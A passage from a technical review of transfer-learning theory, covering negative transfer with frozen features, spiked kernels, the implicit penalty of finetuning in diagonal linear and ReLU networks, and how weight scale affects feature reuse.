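The right-hand side is the share of the target that lies along the pretrained feature. At an alignment of 0.8, this share is 0.64, so negative transfer begins at 320 examples. At an alignment of 0.3, negative transfer begins at 45 examples.

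Noise in the target labels changes the picture, because it hurts the model trained from scratch much more. That model has 500 coefficients through which to fit the noise, and the probe has one. The error from scratch becomes

(1 − n/d) + σ²·(n/d)/(1 − n/d) when n < d, and σ²/(n/d − 1) when n > d.

Both expressions grow without limit as n approaches d, just as noisy source labels are most harmful when the source sample size is close to d. This peak is part of *double descent*, in which the test error falls, rises and falls again.

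As a result, negative transfer can occur in two separate ranges of n. With σ = 0.2, the value in Tahir and colleagues' simulations, and an alignment of 0.5, probing does worse than training from scratch between about 132 and 473 examples. It does better between 473 and 527, around the peak, and worse again beyond that. At an alignment of 0.8, the first range disappears. Training from scratch then matches probing at 400 examples, before the peak, and does better only beyond about 556. For n below d, there is no negative transfer if the alignment is at least 1 − σ. If σ is 1 or more, so that the noise is at least as strong as the signal, probing does better at every n below d.

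The peak also makes useless pretraining look useful. If source and target are at right angles, the pretrained feature contains no information about the target, and the probe does about as well as always predicting zero. With σ = 0.2, the probe still beats training from scratch between 480 and 520 examples, because the model trained from scratch is then worse than predicting zero. Tahir and colleagues call this anomalous positive transfer. It disappeared when they gave the model trained from scratch the best of five weight-decay settings and changed nothing else.

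The choice of baseline therefore matters. *Transfer Learning of Linear Regression with Multiple Pretrained Models* (2026) defines negative transfer against optimally tuned *ridge regression* (linear regression with a penalty on the squared coefficients) because the minimum-norm solution can never beat it. Holding the algorithm fixed, as Wang and colleagues recommend, isolates the effect of the auxiliary data only if the algorithm is a reasonable one.

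Regularising the probe is a different matter, and it doesn't repair negative transfer. With a ridge penalty of strength λ on the output weights, the error for large n is

1 − cos²θ·(1 + 2λ)/(1 + λ)².

The error rises steadily with the ridge penalty λ. At an alignment of 0.8, it is 0.36 without a penalty, 0.43 at λ = 0.5 and 0.52 at λ = 1. A ridge penalty helps when a model has many noisy directions to suppress, but after the collapse only one direction is left, and it is useful. Shrinking it loses some of the signal and cannot restore the directions that pretraining removed. The theorem describes the limit of many examples, so a very small penalty might still help with a few noisy examples.

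### What makes two tasks similar

The idea that transfer depends on shared input features goes back to Lampinen and Ganguli (2018), in *An Analytic Theory of Generalization Dynamics and Transfer Learning*. They studied linear networks that learn two tasks at once, with separate outputs for each, and measured how much the second task lowers the best test error on the first. In the simplest case, each task depends on one direction of the input and has a signal-to-noise ratio s. They proved that the benefit depends only on the two signal-to-noise ratios and the alignment q of the two input directions, not on what the network has to output.

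Weak tasks gain the most from an auxiliary task. With 100 inputs and 50 outputs, a task with strength s below 0.84 can't be detected in its own training data, so a network can't learn it from that data alone. If two tasks have the same strength s, their combined data contain a shared direction of strength s√(1 + q) and another direction, for the difference between the tasks, of strength s√(1 − q). Combining the tasks doubles the number of outputs, which raises the detection threshold to 1, but the shared direction of two tasks with s = 0.84 still exceeds this threshold if q is above about 0.41. The difference between the tasks, however, falls further below the threshold.

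For a task of moderate strength (s = 3), a well-aligned partner task helps and a poorly aligned one interferes. For a very strong task (s = 100), the effect is tiny, and it is negative unless the alignment is nearly perfect. Networks with a nonlinear activation function showed the same pattern. These results come from simultaneous training, so they don't describe learning the source task first and the target task afterwards.

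For that case, Tahir and colleagues showed that the distance between the two datasets, a natural measure of similarity, can be a misleading guide to transfer. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how different two probability distributions are. For tasks with the same inputs and the same label noise, it is the average squared difference between the source and target functions, divided by 2σ². In the linear model with unit-length coefficients, this is (1 − cos θ)/σ². With σ = 0.2, it is 25 for a target at right angles to the source and 50 for a target that is the source with its sign reversed. The reversed task is twice as far away by this measure, yet probing learns it almost perfectly from a few examples and learns nothing about the target at right angles.

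For any source function and any distance, multiplying the source function by a large enough negative number gives a target function that uses the same features and lies at least that far away. In simulations, a second measure, the Wasserstein distance, predicted transfer no better. These results are for frozen features, but when a linear model is fully finetuned, the error grows with the squared distance between the coefficients, so a distance between datasets can be informative.

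### Missing features in ReLU networks

Tahir and colleagues repeated the probing experiment with nonlinear networks. These had two layers of weights and hidden ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The target function was a teacher network with 100 Gaussian inputs and 100 hidden units, and the source function was the same teacher with a fraction μ of its hidden units removed. A student network with 1,000 hidden units first learned the source function, using an exact formula for the error instead of a finite sample. It then retrained its last layer on n target examples without label noise.

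They compared features using the *feature kernel*, the average over all hidden units of the product of a unit's outputs for two inputs. Two networks with the same kernel give the same result when only the last layer is trained. After pretraining, the student's kernel almost matched the source function's kernel, even though the student had ten times as many hidden units as the full teacher. The features therefore reduce to those that the source function uses, which is the nonlinear counterpart of the collapse.

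The probing error has the same two parts as before. One shrinks with n. The other is the part of the target function that no combination of the frozen features can reproduce, and it grows with μ. The theory gives this second part exactly. No formula was known for the error of training from scratch in this setting, but a fit to measurements showed that it falls like n^(−1.18). Negative transfer is predicted to begin where the second part equals this fitted error. The prediction was good for large n but less accurate for small n, where the neglected first part matters.

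Full collapse can be avoided. In a further experiment with 90% of the teacher's units removed, Tahir and colleagues added a pretraining penalty for moving the hidden weights away from their random starting values. A strong penalty keeps the network lazy, and without one it is fully rich. The fully rich network transferred badly at nearly every target sample size, but the best of five penalty strengths avoided negative transfer altogether. They chose that strength by its error on the target task, so the experiment shows that a good intermediate setting exists but not how to find it in advance. Anguita and colleagues also found tasks on which a regime between lazy and rich generalises best.

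### Partly specialised features

What happens between the two extremes has an exact answer in very wide linear networks. Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025), in *Transfer Learning in Infinite Width Feature Learning Networks*, worked with two-layer networks whose width goes to infinity but whose features can still change during training. A single number, here written κ, sets how strongly they change. Near κ = 0, training is lazy. (The paper calls the second stage "fine-tuning", but it trains only the last layer, which is linear probing.)

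Before training, the feature kernel of such a network is just the inner product x·x′ of the two inputs, up to a constant, so all directions count equally. After pretraining on unlimited source data it is

K(x, x′) = x·x′ + χ·(θS·x)(θS·x′), with χ = √(1 + κ²) − 1.

The second term is a *spike* along the source direction. It has the same effect as stretching the inputs along θS by a factor of √(1 + χ), so a coefficient in that direction adds less to the norm that the minimum-norm solution minimizes. The spike's size χ is 0.41 for κ = 1, 2.2 for κ = 3 and about 10 for κ = 11.

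In the limit of many inputs and many target examples, without label noise and with ν = n/d below 1, the loss formula in the paper simplifies to

(1 − ν)·[sin²θ + cos²θ/(1 + χν)²].

The factor 1 − ν is the error when training from scratch. Pretraining speeds up learning of the part of the target along the source by a factor that depends on χ, but does not change how fast the network learns the part at right angles to it. With 50 examples, 500 inputs, an alignment of 0.8 and χ = 10, 1 + χν equals 2, the bracket is 0.36 + 0.64/4 = 0.52 and the error is 0.47.

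| Target examples | Alignment | From scratch | Probing, collapsed features | Probing, spike with χ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| 400 | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.07 |
| 50 | 0.3 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| 400 | 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.91 | 0.18 |

The collapsed features perform best only in the first row, where the tasks are well aligned and data are scarce. The spiked kernel is never worse than training from scratch, because the bracketed term can't exceed 1. This term equals 1 only if pretraining was lazy or the tasks are orthogonal.

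This result differs from the negative transfer in the previous sections because a spiked kernel keeps the other directions at their original strength. Even when χ is enormous, a probe that trains until it fits every example can still use them, and its error approaches (1 − ν)·sin²θ. After a full collapse those directions are gone, and the error stays at sin²θ. Lauditi and colleagues get the same error when they let the strength of feature learning go to infinity in a way that also removes the other directions. The two cases are closer when training stops early, because gradient descent learns each direction at a speed proportional to its strength in the kernel. With χ = 10, the other directions take about eleven times as long to learn as the source direction, so a probe that stops early will have used little besides the source direction.

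### Too few source examples

Negative transfer cannot occur in the spiked model because the source data is assumed to be unlimited. With a limited source sample, pretraining also strengthens directions that matter only by chance in that sample, so the representation itself overfits.

The collapsed network shows this most simply. Suppose that it sees n₁ noise-free source examples, fewer than d. It learns the minimum-norm solution, whose direction is a mixture of θS and a random direction g at right angles to it. The squared share of θS in the mixture is n₁/d. If the target has no overlap with g, the probing error is

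1 − (n₁/d)·cos²θ,

however many target examples there are. With 250 source examples and 500 inputs, it is 0.5 even when the target task is identical to the source task. At an alignment of 0.8 it is 0.68, and training from scratch overtakes it after 160 target examples instead of 320.

For features that have only partly specialised, Lauditi and colleagues found that the kernel acquires three extra terms instead of one: the spike along θS with strength c₂, a second spike along g with strength c₃, and a cross term with strength c₁ that mixes the two directions. When the target equals the source, the error is

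(1 − ν)·[(1 + c₃ν)² + c₁²ν²]/[(1 + c₂ν)(1 + c₃ν) − c₁²ν²]².

A larger c₂ always lowers it. The accidental spike does harm only through the cross term, which tilts the strengthened direction away from θS. Without that term, c₃ cancels because the target doesn't use the spike's direction. For example, when c₁ = 1 and c₂ = c₃ = 0.5, the error with 50 target examples is 0.84, slightly lower than the 0.9 from training from scratch. With 400 examples it is 0.30, compared with 0.20 from scratch.

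The formula gives a loss above the scratch baseline only if c₁² is larger than c₂c₃, which means pretraining has left some direction weaker than it was at initialisation. Negative transfer is therefore possible in this model, but whether it occurs for a given source sample is still open, because the three strengths depend on κ and the amount of source data through equations that the paper doesn't solve.

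On real images, feature learning on the source task helped most when target data were scarce. Lauditi and colleagues trained a two-layer ReLU network to separate airplanes from cars in CIFAR-10, then froze the features and retrained the output layer to separate airplanes from trucks. Stronger feature learning during pretraining gave lower test loss with few target images, but the advantage shrank as the number of images grew, until the loss curves for different strengths merged. Both tasks include airplanes, which presumably makes transfer easier.

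### Features that keep learning

Most finetuning lets the features change again on the target task. Lauditi and colleagues extended their theory to this case by adding a second parameter, κ₂, that sets the strength of feature learning on the target task. In a two-layer network of infinite width, the hidden units evolve independently, and pretraining affects finetuning only through each unit's weights at the end of pretraining. In deeper networks, the whole history of pretraining matters, and the equations become much harder to use. The two-layer theory closely matched simulations of ReLU networks with 20,000 hidden units.

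The first experiment paired an easy source task with a harder target task. The source labels were a linear function θ·x of 100 inputs, with 1,000 examples, and the target labels were its square, (θ·x)², with 100 examples. Pretraining lowered the test loss on the target, which makes sense because the network can learn the direction θ from the source task, and the target depends on the same direction. A larger κ₂ brought faster gains early in training but also made the network forget more of the source task. An intermediate value gave the best combination of low target loss and little forgetting.

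In the opposite order, pretraining didn't help. The source was the degree-5 Hermite polynomial along one direction, with 1,000 examples, and the target was the degree-2 polynomial along a direction with an overlap of 0.8, with 600 examples. Lauditi and colleagues suggest that the source leaves behind rapidly varying features that the simpler target doesn't need. Alternatively, 1,000 examples may have been too few for pretraining to find the source's hidden direction, because a degree-5 Hermite polynomial has an information exponent of 5, which makes the search extremely slow from a random start. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is correct.

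Pretraining helped more in the image experiment. A network was trained to distinguish cars from birds on 10,000 images, then ships from trucks on 200. Although the two tasks shared no categories, this network reached a lower test loss than one trained from scratch at every value of κ₂ tested. The benefit became small with more ship and truck images.

Across these experiments, letting the features adapt to the target task helped most when target data were limited, which is also when inherited features are most valuable. But a network that adapts strongly can lose what it inherited. *To Retain or to Adapt?* (2026) reports a related trade-off in deep linear networks that learn a sequence of tasks. Rich training improved transfer when the tasks shared structure, but when the features from earlier tasks were poorly aligned with later ones, it made the final result depend more on what the network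 had learned before.

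## The penalty that finetuning implicitly minimises

A diagonal linear network, unlike a single-layer linear model, can transfer information about which inputs matter without transferring the source coefficients. Lippl and Lindsey derived the solution this network reaches when its starting weights come from pretraining.

### Pretraining, resetting and finetuning

Each input i in their network has two pathways, a plus pathway and a minus pathway. Each pathway has a first-layer weight u and a second-layer or *readout* weight v, and the coefficient is the difference between the two products:

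βᵢ = uᵢ⁺vᵢ⁺ − uᵢ⁻vᵢ⁻.

The two pathways let a coefficient take either sign. They also let the network start with an output of zero without getting stuck there, as it would if all the weights were zero.

Pretraining starts from vanishingly small weights and continues until the network fits the auxiliary data exactly. For each input i, the network learns a coefficient sᵢ. One of the input's two pathways grows to produce sᵢ while the other stays near zero. Because training from tiny weights keeps the two layers matched in size, both weights in the growing pathway end up with size √|sᵢ|.

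The next step is a reset. Lippl and Lindsey add up the first-layer weights of the two pathways and give both pathways the sum, √|sᵢ|. They then set every readout weight to the same small number, ε. The pathways now cancel, and the network outputs zero for every input. The source function has disappeared from the output and survives only in the sizes of the first-layer weights. Anguita and colleagues use the same procedure and explain why they rebalance the pathways. The signs within a pathway never change during training, so without this step the network would also favour coefficients with the same sign as in pretraining. (Declèves and colleagues keep the pretrained predictor instead of resetting it, a case that a later section covers.)

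Finetuning then trains all the weights by gradient flow until the network fits the target examples exactly. In the plus pathway, u and v each change at a rate proportional to the other. Their sum therefore grows exponentially while their difference shrinks at the same rate, and in the minus pathway the roles are reversed. Multiplying out the products gives

βᵢ = hᵢ·sinh(zᵢ), with hᵢ = |sᵢ| + ε².

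hᵢ measures the head start that pretraining gave to input i, and zᵢ is the total push that training applied to it. Each training example contributes the value of input i in that example times a number specific to the example, and zᵢ is the sum of these contributions. The formulas for a and b in the earlier example with the input (2, 1) are a special case in which both inputs have the same head start, 2α².

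This equation determines the penalty. Suppose that the final coefficients minimise a sum of penalties P(βᵢ) among all solutions that fit the data. Calculus then requires the slopes P′(βᵢ) to be a combination of the training inputs. The numbers zᵢ are such a combination, and zᵢ = arcsinh(βᵢ/hᵢ), so the slope of the penalty must be arcsinh(β/h), up to a constant factor. Integrating it, and choosing the factor 2 to match the paper, gives

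P(β) = 2·[β·arcsinh(β/h) − √(β² + h²) + h].

Lippl and Lindsey state this result as Corollary 2, in the equivalent form h·q(2β/h), where q is the function from Woodworth and colleagues' theorem. They derive it from a more general theorem in *On the Implicit Bias of Initialization Shape* (Azulay, Moroshko and colleagues, 2021), which allows the two layers to start at different sizes. In that theorem, the penalty depends on the starting weights only through the sum u² + v². The corollary is exact, but it assumes that both stages of training reach zero error and that the weights before pretraining were infinitesimally small.

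In the earlier example, where the network must satisfy 2a + b = 2, tiny and equal starting weights led almost to the sparse solution (1, 0). Now suppose that pretraining gave the coefficients (0, 1) and that ε is 0.001. The head starts are then 0.000001 for the first input and about 1 for the second, and finetuning ends almost exactly at (0, 2). The result would be the same if the second source coefficient were −1, since the formula uses only its size. A single-layer model, by contrast, would end at (0.4, 1.2) from (0, 1) and at (1.2, −0.4) from (0, −1).

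### What a feature costs after pretraining

When β is small compared with the head start h, the penalty is close to β²/h, which is a weighted ℓ2 penalty. When β is much larger than h, the penalty is close to 2|β|·(log(2|β|/h) − 1), which grows only slightly faster than |β| and so acts much like an ℓ1 penalty. The same network can therefore be in the lazy regime for some inputs and in the rich regime for others.

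Two numbers describe where a coefficient lies between these limits. The *ℓ-order* is the percentage by which the penalty rises when the target coefficient β rises by one per cent. It is 2 for a squared penalty and 1 for an absolute-value penalty. The *pretraining dependence* is the percentage by which the penalty changes when the pretrained coefficient s rises by one per cent. It is −1 if the penalty is inversely proportional to s and 0 if s has no effect. Lippl and Lindsey introduced both measures and called the second feature dependence; Anguita and colleagues renamed it.

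For a target coefficient of 1 and a readout reset to zero, the formula gives these values:

| Pretrained coefficient | Penalty | ℓ-order | Pretraining dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 2.00 | −1.00 |
| 1 | 0.93 | 1.89 | −0.89 |
| 0.1 | 4.2 | 1.43 | −0.43 |
| 0.001 | 13.2 | 1.15 | −0.15 |

Reusing features with large pretrained coefficients incurs only a small penalty, and the penalty does little to encourage sparsity among them. Suppose that two inputs carry the same signal, and the network could use one with a coefficient of 1 or both with coefficients of 0.5. If both had a pretrained coefficient of 1, the penalty for using both would be 48% lower than for using one, close to the 50% reduction under a pure ℓ2 penalty. Finetuning would therefore use both.

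The penalty is large for features that pretraining barely used. With ε = 0.001, the value in the experiments, an input whose pretrained coefficient was exactly zero has a head start of only 0.000001. The penalty for a coefficient of 1 on that input is 27, about 29 times the penalty for the same coefficient on an input whose pretrained coefficient was 1. The penalty's ℓ-order for the unused input is 1.07, so finetuning selects new features sparsely, much as training from scratch with tiny weights does. The readout weight for such an input can't start at exactly zero, because training could then never use the input.

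The row for 0.1 lies between the two. Using both of two identical inputs still lowers the penalty by 29%, compared with 10% in the last row, but the bias towards sparsity is already noticeable, and the penalty still depends substantially on pretraining. Lippl and Lindsey call this regime *nested feature selection*. Finetuning is biased towards inherited features over new ones, and towards using only a few of the inherited ones. This suits a target task that depends on a small part of what the auxiliary task required.

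How strongly the penalty favours sparsity depends only on the ratio of β to h, so a feature's regime depends on both its target and pretrained coefficients. With a pretrained coefficient of 1, the ℓ-order is 1.89 if the target coefficient is 1 and 1.43 if it is 10. The next section covers rescaling the weights between pretraining and finetuning to change this ratio deliberately.

Linear probing in this network freezes the first layer and trains the readout from zero. Among the solutions that fit the training data, it reaches the one that minimises Σᵢ βᵢ²/|sᵢ|. The finetuning penalty approaches this sum when the coefficients are small. The probe's penalty stays quadratic however large β becomes, and it is infinite for a nonzero coefficient on an input with s = 0. Finetuning can enlarge the first-layer weight along with the readout, so its penalty grows much more slowly for large coefficients.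 At a pretrained coefficient of 0.1 and a target coefficient of 1, the probe's penalty is 10 and finetuning's is 4.2.

### Why the two measures add up to 1

In every row of the table, the ℓ-order and the pretraining dependence sum to 1. Lippl and Lindsey proved this as an exact law (their Proposition 4) by calculating the derivatives of each penalty. When the readout is zero, the law also follows from how the penalty scales.

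With ε = 0 the head start is simply |s|, and the penalty for positive β and s is P(β, s) = s·q(2β/s). Doubling both β and s leaves the ratio 2β/s unchanged and doubles the factor in front, so the penalty doubles. Raising both by one per cent must therefore raise the penalty by one per cent. The part of this rise that comes from β is the ℓ-order, and the part that comes from s is the pretraining dependence. In symbols,

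β·∂P/∂β + s·∂P/∂s = P,

and dividing by P gives ℓ-order + pretraining dependence = 1.

Under this law, the strongest reuse, a dependence of −1, comes with an ℓ-order of 2 and so no preference for sparsity, while the strongest preference for sparsity, an ℓ-order of 1, comes with no dependence on pretraining. A target task that uses a few of the inherited features would benefit from both at full strength, but the network can have only some of each.

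One sentence in the paper describes the dependence as "near 0" when the pretrained and target coefficients are both about 1, where the ℓ-order is close to 2. This contradicts the law, which gives a dependence of −0.89 there, so the penalty is nearly inversely proportional to the pretrained coefficient. The paper's prediction that sparsity among the inherited features has little benefit in this case is unaffected, because it is based on the ℓ-order.

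The argument fails if ε is not zero, since doubling β and s then no longer doubles the head start |s| + ε². In that case the sum is

1 + (ℓ-order − 1)·ε²/(|s| + ε²),

which lies between 1 and 2. With ε = 0.001 the correction is negligible for any feature that pretraining used appreciably. For an input with s = 0, the dependence is zero and the sum equals the ℓ-order. Anguita and colleagues proved that the sum lies between 1 and 2 for all the starting weights that they consider, including pretraining that does not start from tiny weights, and that the ℓ-order and the dependence stay within 1 to 2 and −1 to 0. A large readout weight can therefore make finetuning both indifferent to sparsity and indifferent to pretraining, but no choice can give an ℓ-order of 1 with a dependence of −1.

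### How multi-task learning differs

In multi-task learning, the two tasks share the first layer and have separate readouts. Lippl and Lindsey asked which coefficients this method finds if it minimises the sum of the squared weights. For a single feature with first-layer weight u, the readout weights must be s/u for the auxiliary task and β/u for the target. The sum of squares, u² + (s² + β²)/u², is smallest when u² = √(s² + β²). The total over all features is then

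2·Σᵢ √(sᵢ² + βᵢ²).

This penalty is the *group lasso*. It favours solutions in which both tasks use the same few features. A feature that the auxiliary task uses already contributes 2|s| to the penalty, so also using it for the target task adds only 2·(√(s² + β²) − |s|).

This extra cost also doubles when s and β both double, so it obeys the same law. Its ℓ-order has a simple form, 1 + |s|/√(s² + β²). For a target coefficient of 1:

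| Auxiliary coefficient | Extra cost, multi-task | ℓ-order, multi-task | Penalty, finetuning | ℓ-order, finetuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.83 | 1.71 | 0.93 | 1.89 |
| 0.1 | 1.81 | 1.10 | 4.2 | 1.43 |
| 0.001 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 13.2 | 1.15 |

The two methods treat strong shared features alike but differ on weak ones. In multi-task learning, the penalty on a feature with an auxiliary coefficient of 0.1 is nearly as large as the penalty on a new feature, and its dependence on the auxiliary task is only −0.10. In finetuning, the penalties are still far apart, at 4.2 for the weak feature and 13.2 for a new one. Finetuning therefore favours inherited features, while still selecting among them, over a wider range of coefficients. It also favours reuse more strongly overall, because its penalty on a new feature grows with the logarithm of 1/h, while in multi-task learning that penalty is 2 however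 small the starting weights were.

The multi-task penalty is less well supported than Corollary 2. With weight decay, minimising the penalty is an explicit part of the training objective. Without it, Lippl and Lindsey assume that training from small weights has about the same effect. They cite a proof for the single-output diagonal network and results for the cross-entropy loss used in classification, but neither covers two outputs trained with squared error.

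Other work on explicit weight decay supports the general picture. *Variation Spaces for Multi-Output Neural Networks* (2023) proves that weight decay encourages a network's outputs to depend on the same few neurons. *The Effects of Multi-Task Learning on ReLU Neural Network Functions* (2024) shows that tasks with different labels on the same inputs can have very different solutions when one network learns them together than when they are learned separately, even if the tasks are unrelated. According to *A New Neural Kernel Regime* (Nakhleh et al., 2024), learning many tasks together approximately becomes an ℓ2 problem over fixed features. The group lasso formula makes this plausible. If the other tasks use a feature with combined strength S, a new task that uses it with a much smaller strength β adds only about β²/S to the penalty, which is quadratic in β.

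### Tests with known coefficients

To test the linear theory, Lippl and Lindsey used a teacher-student model with 1,000 inputs. The auxiliary and target tasks each depended on 40 inputs, and the two sets overlapped fully, partly or not at all. The active coefficients were +1 or −1. The network saw 1,024 auxiliary examples, enough to determine all 1,000 auxiliary coefficients in a linear model, and a varying number of target examples. Training continued until the mean squared error fell below 10⁻¹⁰, so the results reflect which fitting solution the network found rather than how well it fitted.

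When both tasks depended on the same 40 inputs, finetuning and multi-task learning each needed fewer target examples than training from scratch. When the tasks had no relevant inputs in common, both methods nearly matched a network trained from scratch with tiny initial weights and did much better than one with large initial weights. Preferring 40 irrelevant inputs therefore did little harm when the network could still use the other 960 under an ℓ1-like penalty.

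Lindsey and Lippl (2023), in *Implicit Regularization of Multi-Task Learning and Finetuning in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, the first version of the same work, report that finetuning and multi-task learning beat both training from scratch and linear probing when the tasks partially overlap. The probe cannot use inputs that the auxiliary task didn't need, and a network trained from scratch has to find all 40 inputs. A finetuned network can reuse the shared inputs and search for the rest.

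In the nested design, the target used only a subset of the 40 auxiliary inputs. Neither finetuning nor multi-task learning became substantially more efficient as this subset shrank, although a smaller subset would make the task easier for a learner that favours sparse solutions. The theory predicts this because the pretrained and target coefficients had the same size. Finetuning then has an ℓ-order of 1.89, and a learner with that ℓ-order spreads its coefficients over all the inherited inputs. When Lippl and Lindsey shrank the weights after pretraining, finetuning did exploit the sparsity.

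They also measured the penalties directly. With few target examples, the finetuned network's solution had a lower finetuning penalty than the true coefficients, and the multi-task solution had a lower group lasso penalty. Both penalties approached those of the true coefficients as the number of examples increased. This is more direct evidence than sample efficiency alone, because a network that minimises a penalty should find a solution with a lower penalty than the true coefficients whenever the data allow one. Networks trained from scratch did not consistently have lower penalties. With few examples, the learned target coefficients were also concentrated on the 40 auxiliary inputs.

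### Neurons that can turn

In a diagonal network, each feature is one of the inputs, and training can only strengthen or weaken it. In a network with a hidden layer of ReLU units, a feature is the output of a hidden neuron, which depends on the direction of the neuron's input weights. Finetuning can change that direction as well as rescale the feature. Anguita and colleagues note that training a ReLU network can be split into changes of direction and changes of size, and that the changes of size follow the same equations as a diagonal linear network.

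Lippl and Lindsey did not derive a penalty for ReLU networks from gradient flow. They assumed instead that finetuning finds the fitting solution with the smallest total squared change in the weights, and calculated what this implies for the function that the network computes (Proposition 3). Consider one neuron whose input weights have length √s after pretraining. This is the length that balanced layers give a neuron with coefficient s. Finetuning should give the neuron a coefficient m and turn it so that the cosine between its old and new directions is ρ. If the new input weights have length u, the readout weight must be m/u. With a readout reset to zero, the squared change is

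m²/u² + u² + s − 2ρu√s.

The penalty is the smallest value of this expression over all lengths u, which occurs when u⁴ − ρ√s·u³ − m² = 0. The last three terms of the expression are the squared distance between the old and new input weights, so turning the neuron increases the penalty. For a neuron that pretraining left at zero, the penalty is 2m, the same as for a new feature in multi-task learning.

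In multi-task learning, a neuron has one direction for both tasks. Two tasks that need different directions therefore need two neurons, however close the directions are, and the second neuron costs the full 2m. For a pretrained coefficient of 1, the formulas give:

| Cosine between old and new direction | Finetuning, m = 1 | Multi-task, m = 1 | Finetuning, m = 0.1 | Multi-task, m = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
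| 1 (same direction) | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 0.94 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.93 | 2 | 0.79 | 0.2 |
| unused neuron | 2 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

For a target coefficient of 1, turning a pretrained neuron by about 26 degrees (a cosine of 0.9) adds less than half the penalty of using a new neuron that starts at zero, so finetuning can benefit from a feature that is only similar to the one it needs. By 60 degrees this advantage has almost disappeared. For a target coefficient of 0.1, the advantage is already gone at 26 degrees, because turning a long weight vector adds the same penalty however little the target task uses the neuron.

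Turning a neuron also strengthens the preference for sparsity. With s = m = 1, the ℓ-order is 1.57 if the neuron keeps its direction and 1.21 if the cosine between its old and new directions is 0.9. Much of the penalty for turning a neuron doesn't depend on how much the neuron is used, so the total penalty is lower when a few neurons turn and are used fully. Nested feature selection can therefore occur in a ReLU network even when the pretrained and target coefficients are equal.

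With a zero readout, the ℓ-order and the pretraining dependence still add up to 1, but they can fall outside the range found in diagonal networks. For m = 0.1 and a cosine of 0.9, the ℓ-order is about 0.12 and the pretraining dependence is +0.88. In this case, a larger pretrained coefficient increases the penalty on the feature, because a larger weight vector has to rotate.

### How far gradient descent follows the ReLU penalty

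Proposition 3 exactly describes the solution with the smallest change in weights, but gradient descent is not guaranteed to find that solution. Vardi and Shamir (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in ReLU Networks with the Square Loss*, proved that even for a single ReLU neuron starting from zero, no non-constant function of the weights predicts the solution that gradient flow reaches.

In one of Vardi and Shamir's examples, the neuron has three inputs. The training examples are (3, −1, 0) with the label 16, (4, 2, 0) with the label 18, and (0, 5, 5) with the label 0. The weights (5, −1, 0) fit all three and have the smallest norm, but gradient flow ends with a third weight between −0.22 and −0.20. Early in training the neuron responds to the third example, and the error pushes the third weight down. Then the neuron switches off for that example, and nothing pushes the weight back. The final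 weights thus depend on when the neuron switched off for each example, and no fixed penalty can account for that. Vardi and Shamir also proved that, for the same neuron, the norm of gradient flow's solution is at most twice the smallest norm that fits the data.

For the diagonal network, the assumed penalty on the change in the weights can be compared with the exact one. With a target coefficient of 1 and a readout near zero, the assumed penalty is about 5 times as large for an unused feature as for one with a pretrained coefficient of 1. Under the exact penalty from gradient flow, with ε = 0.001, the ratio is about 29, and it grows as ε shrinks. The assumed penalty therefore ranks these features correctly but understates the difference between them. For ReLU networks, it has to be judged by its predictions.

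### Correlated features in experiments

Lippl and Lindsey tested those predictions with a student network of 1,000 hidden ReLU units and an auxiliary teacher with six. When the target teacher used the same features as the auxiliary teacher, multi-task learning did better than finetuning if there were few target examples. When the target teacher's features had a cosine similarity of 0.9 to the auxiliary teacher's, finetuning beat both multi-task learning and training from scratch. In that case, multi-task learning beat training from scratch only when target examples were scarce.

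Even without any rescaling of the weights, finetuning also benefited from nested tasks, in which the target used some of the six auxiliary features, whereas multi-task learning did not. Lippl and Lindsey then grouped the hidden neurons by the direction of their input weights. When the target depended on a single auxiliary feature, the finetuned networks had learned effectively a one-feature solution, while a multi-task network has to keep all six features for the auxiliary task.

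The 2023 version reported the benefits from correlated features and nested tasks before there was a formula for the ReLU penalty, so the penalty explains those results after the fact. A later experiment tested a prediction made in advance, that the benefit from correlated features should vanish if the target coefficients are much smaller than the auxiliary ones, as in the columns for m = 0.1 above. As predicted, with smaller target coefficients, finetuning still beat training from scratch when the directions were identical, but no longer when they were only correlated.

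Finetuning's ability to turn neurons is a disadvantage when there is too little data to determine which way to turn them. Lindsey and Lippl tested a target task in which some features were identical to those of the auxiliary task and others were only correlated with them, which is probably closer to most practical cases. Multi-task learning did better with few target examples, and finetuning did better with more. They suggest that with few examples, finetuning couldn't identify the correct directions and turned neurons that it should have left alone. They found the same crossover on an image task, although there is no direct way to check which features of a deep image network are identical and which are only correlated.

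## How the scale of the weights changes what is reused

The finetuning penalty in the previous section assumes that pretraining starts from vanishingly small weights, equal in size in both layers. Real networks start from larger weights, often of different sizes in different layers. Anguita and colleagues solved the diagonal linear network for starting weights of any size. The penalty keeps the same form, and the starting weights affect it only through h, the head start each input has when finetuning begins.

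### Three scales

Before pretraining, the two pathways of each input start with the same weights, u₀ in the first layer and v₀ in the readout. The theory has three settings:

- The overall scale, c = u₀² + v₀², measures how large the weights are before pretraining.
- The relative scale, λ = (u₀² − v₀²)/c, compares the two layers before pretraining. It is 0 when they are equal, 1 when all the weight is in the first layer and −1 when it is all in the readout.
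- The readout scale, ε, is the size that the reset gives the readout weights just before finetuning.

If pretraining gives an input the coefficient s, its head start is

h = (1 + λ)·(c + √(c² + s²)) + ε².

Anguita and colleagues write the penalty with a constant k = 4h² for each input (their Theorem 4.1). The formula here follows from their proof, but the printed theorem gives ε² half the weight. If c is vanishingly small and λ is 0, the formula reduces to the |s| + ε² of Lippl and Lindsey.

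The proof uses two quantities that gradient flow conserves for each input. In each pathway, the squared first-layer weight minus the squared readout weight stays at λc. Across the two pathways, the product of the first-layer weights plus the product of the readout weights stays at c. These conserved quantities and the learned coefficient s determine all four weights at the end of pretraining. The reset then adds the two first-layer weights, and the square of their sum is the first term of h.

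The relative scale changes how the weights store the solution that pretraining reaches, but not the solution itself, which depends only on c. This difference matters only when the network goes on to learn a second task. In ordinary two-layer linear networks, the relative scale also affects training on a single task. Dominé, Anguita and colleagues (2024), in *From Lazy to Rich*, solved the training of such networks exactly and found that, at the same overall scale, different relative scales can lead to very different learning curves and internal representations. They also showed that a common way of initialising very wide networks comes close to the starting conditions their solution assumes.

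### What each scale does to the penalty

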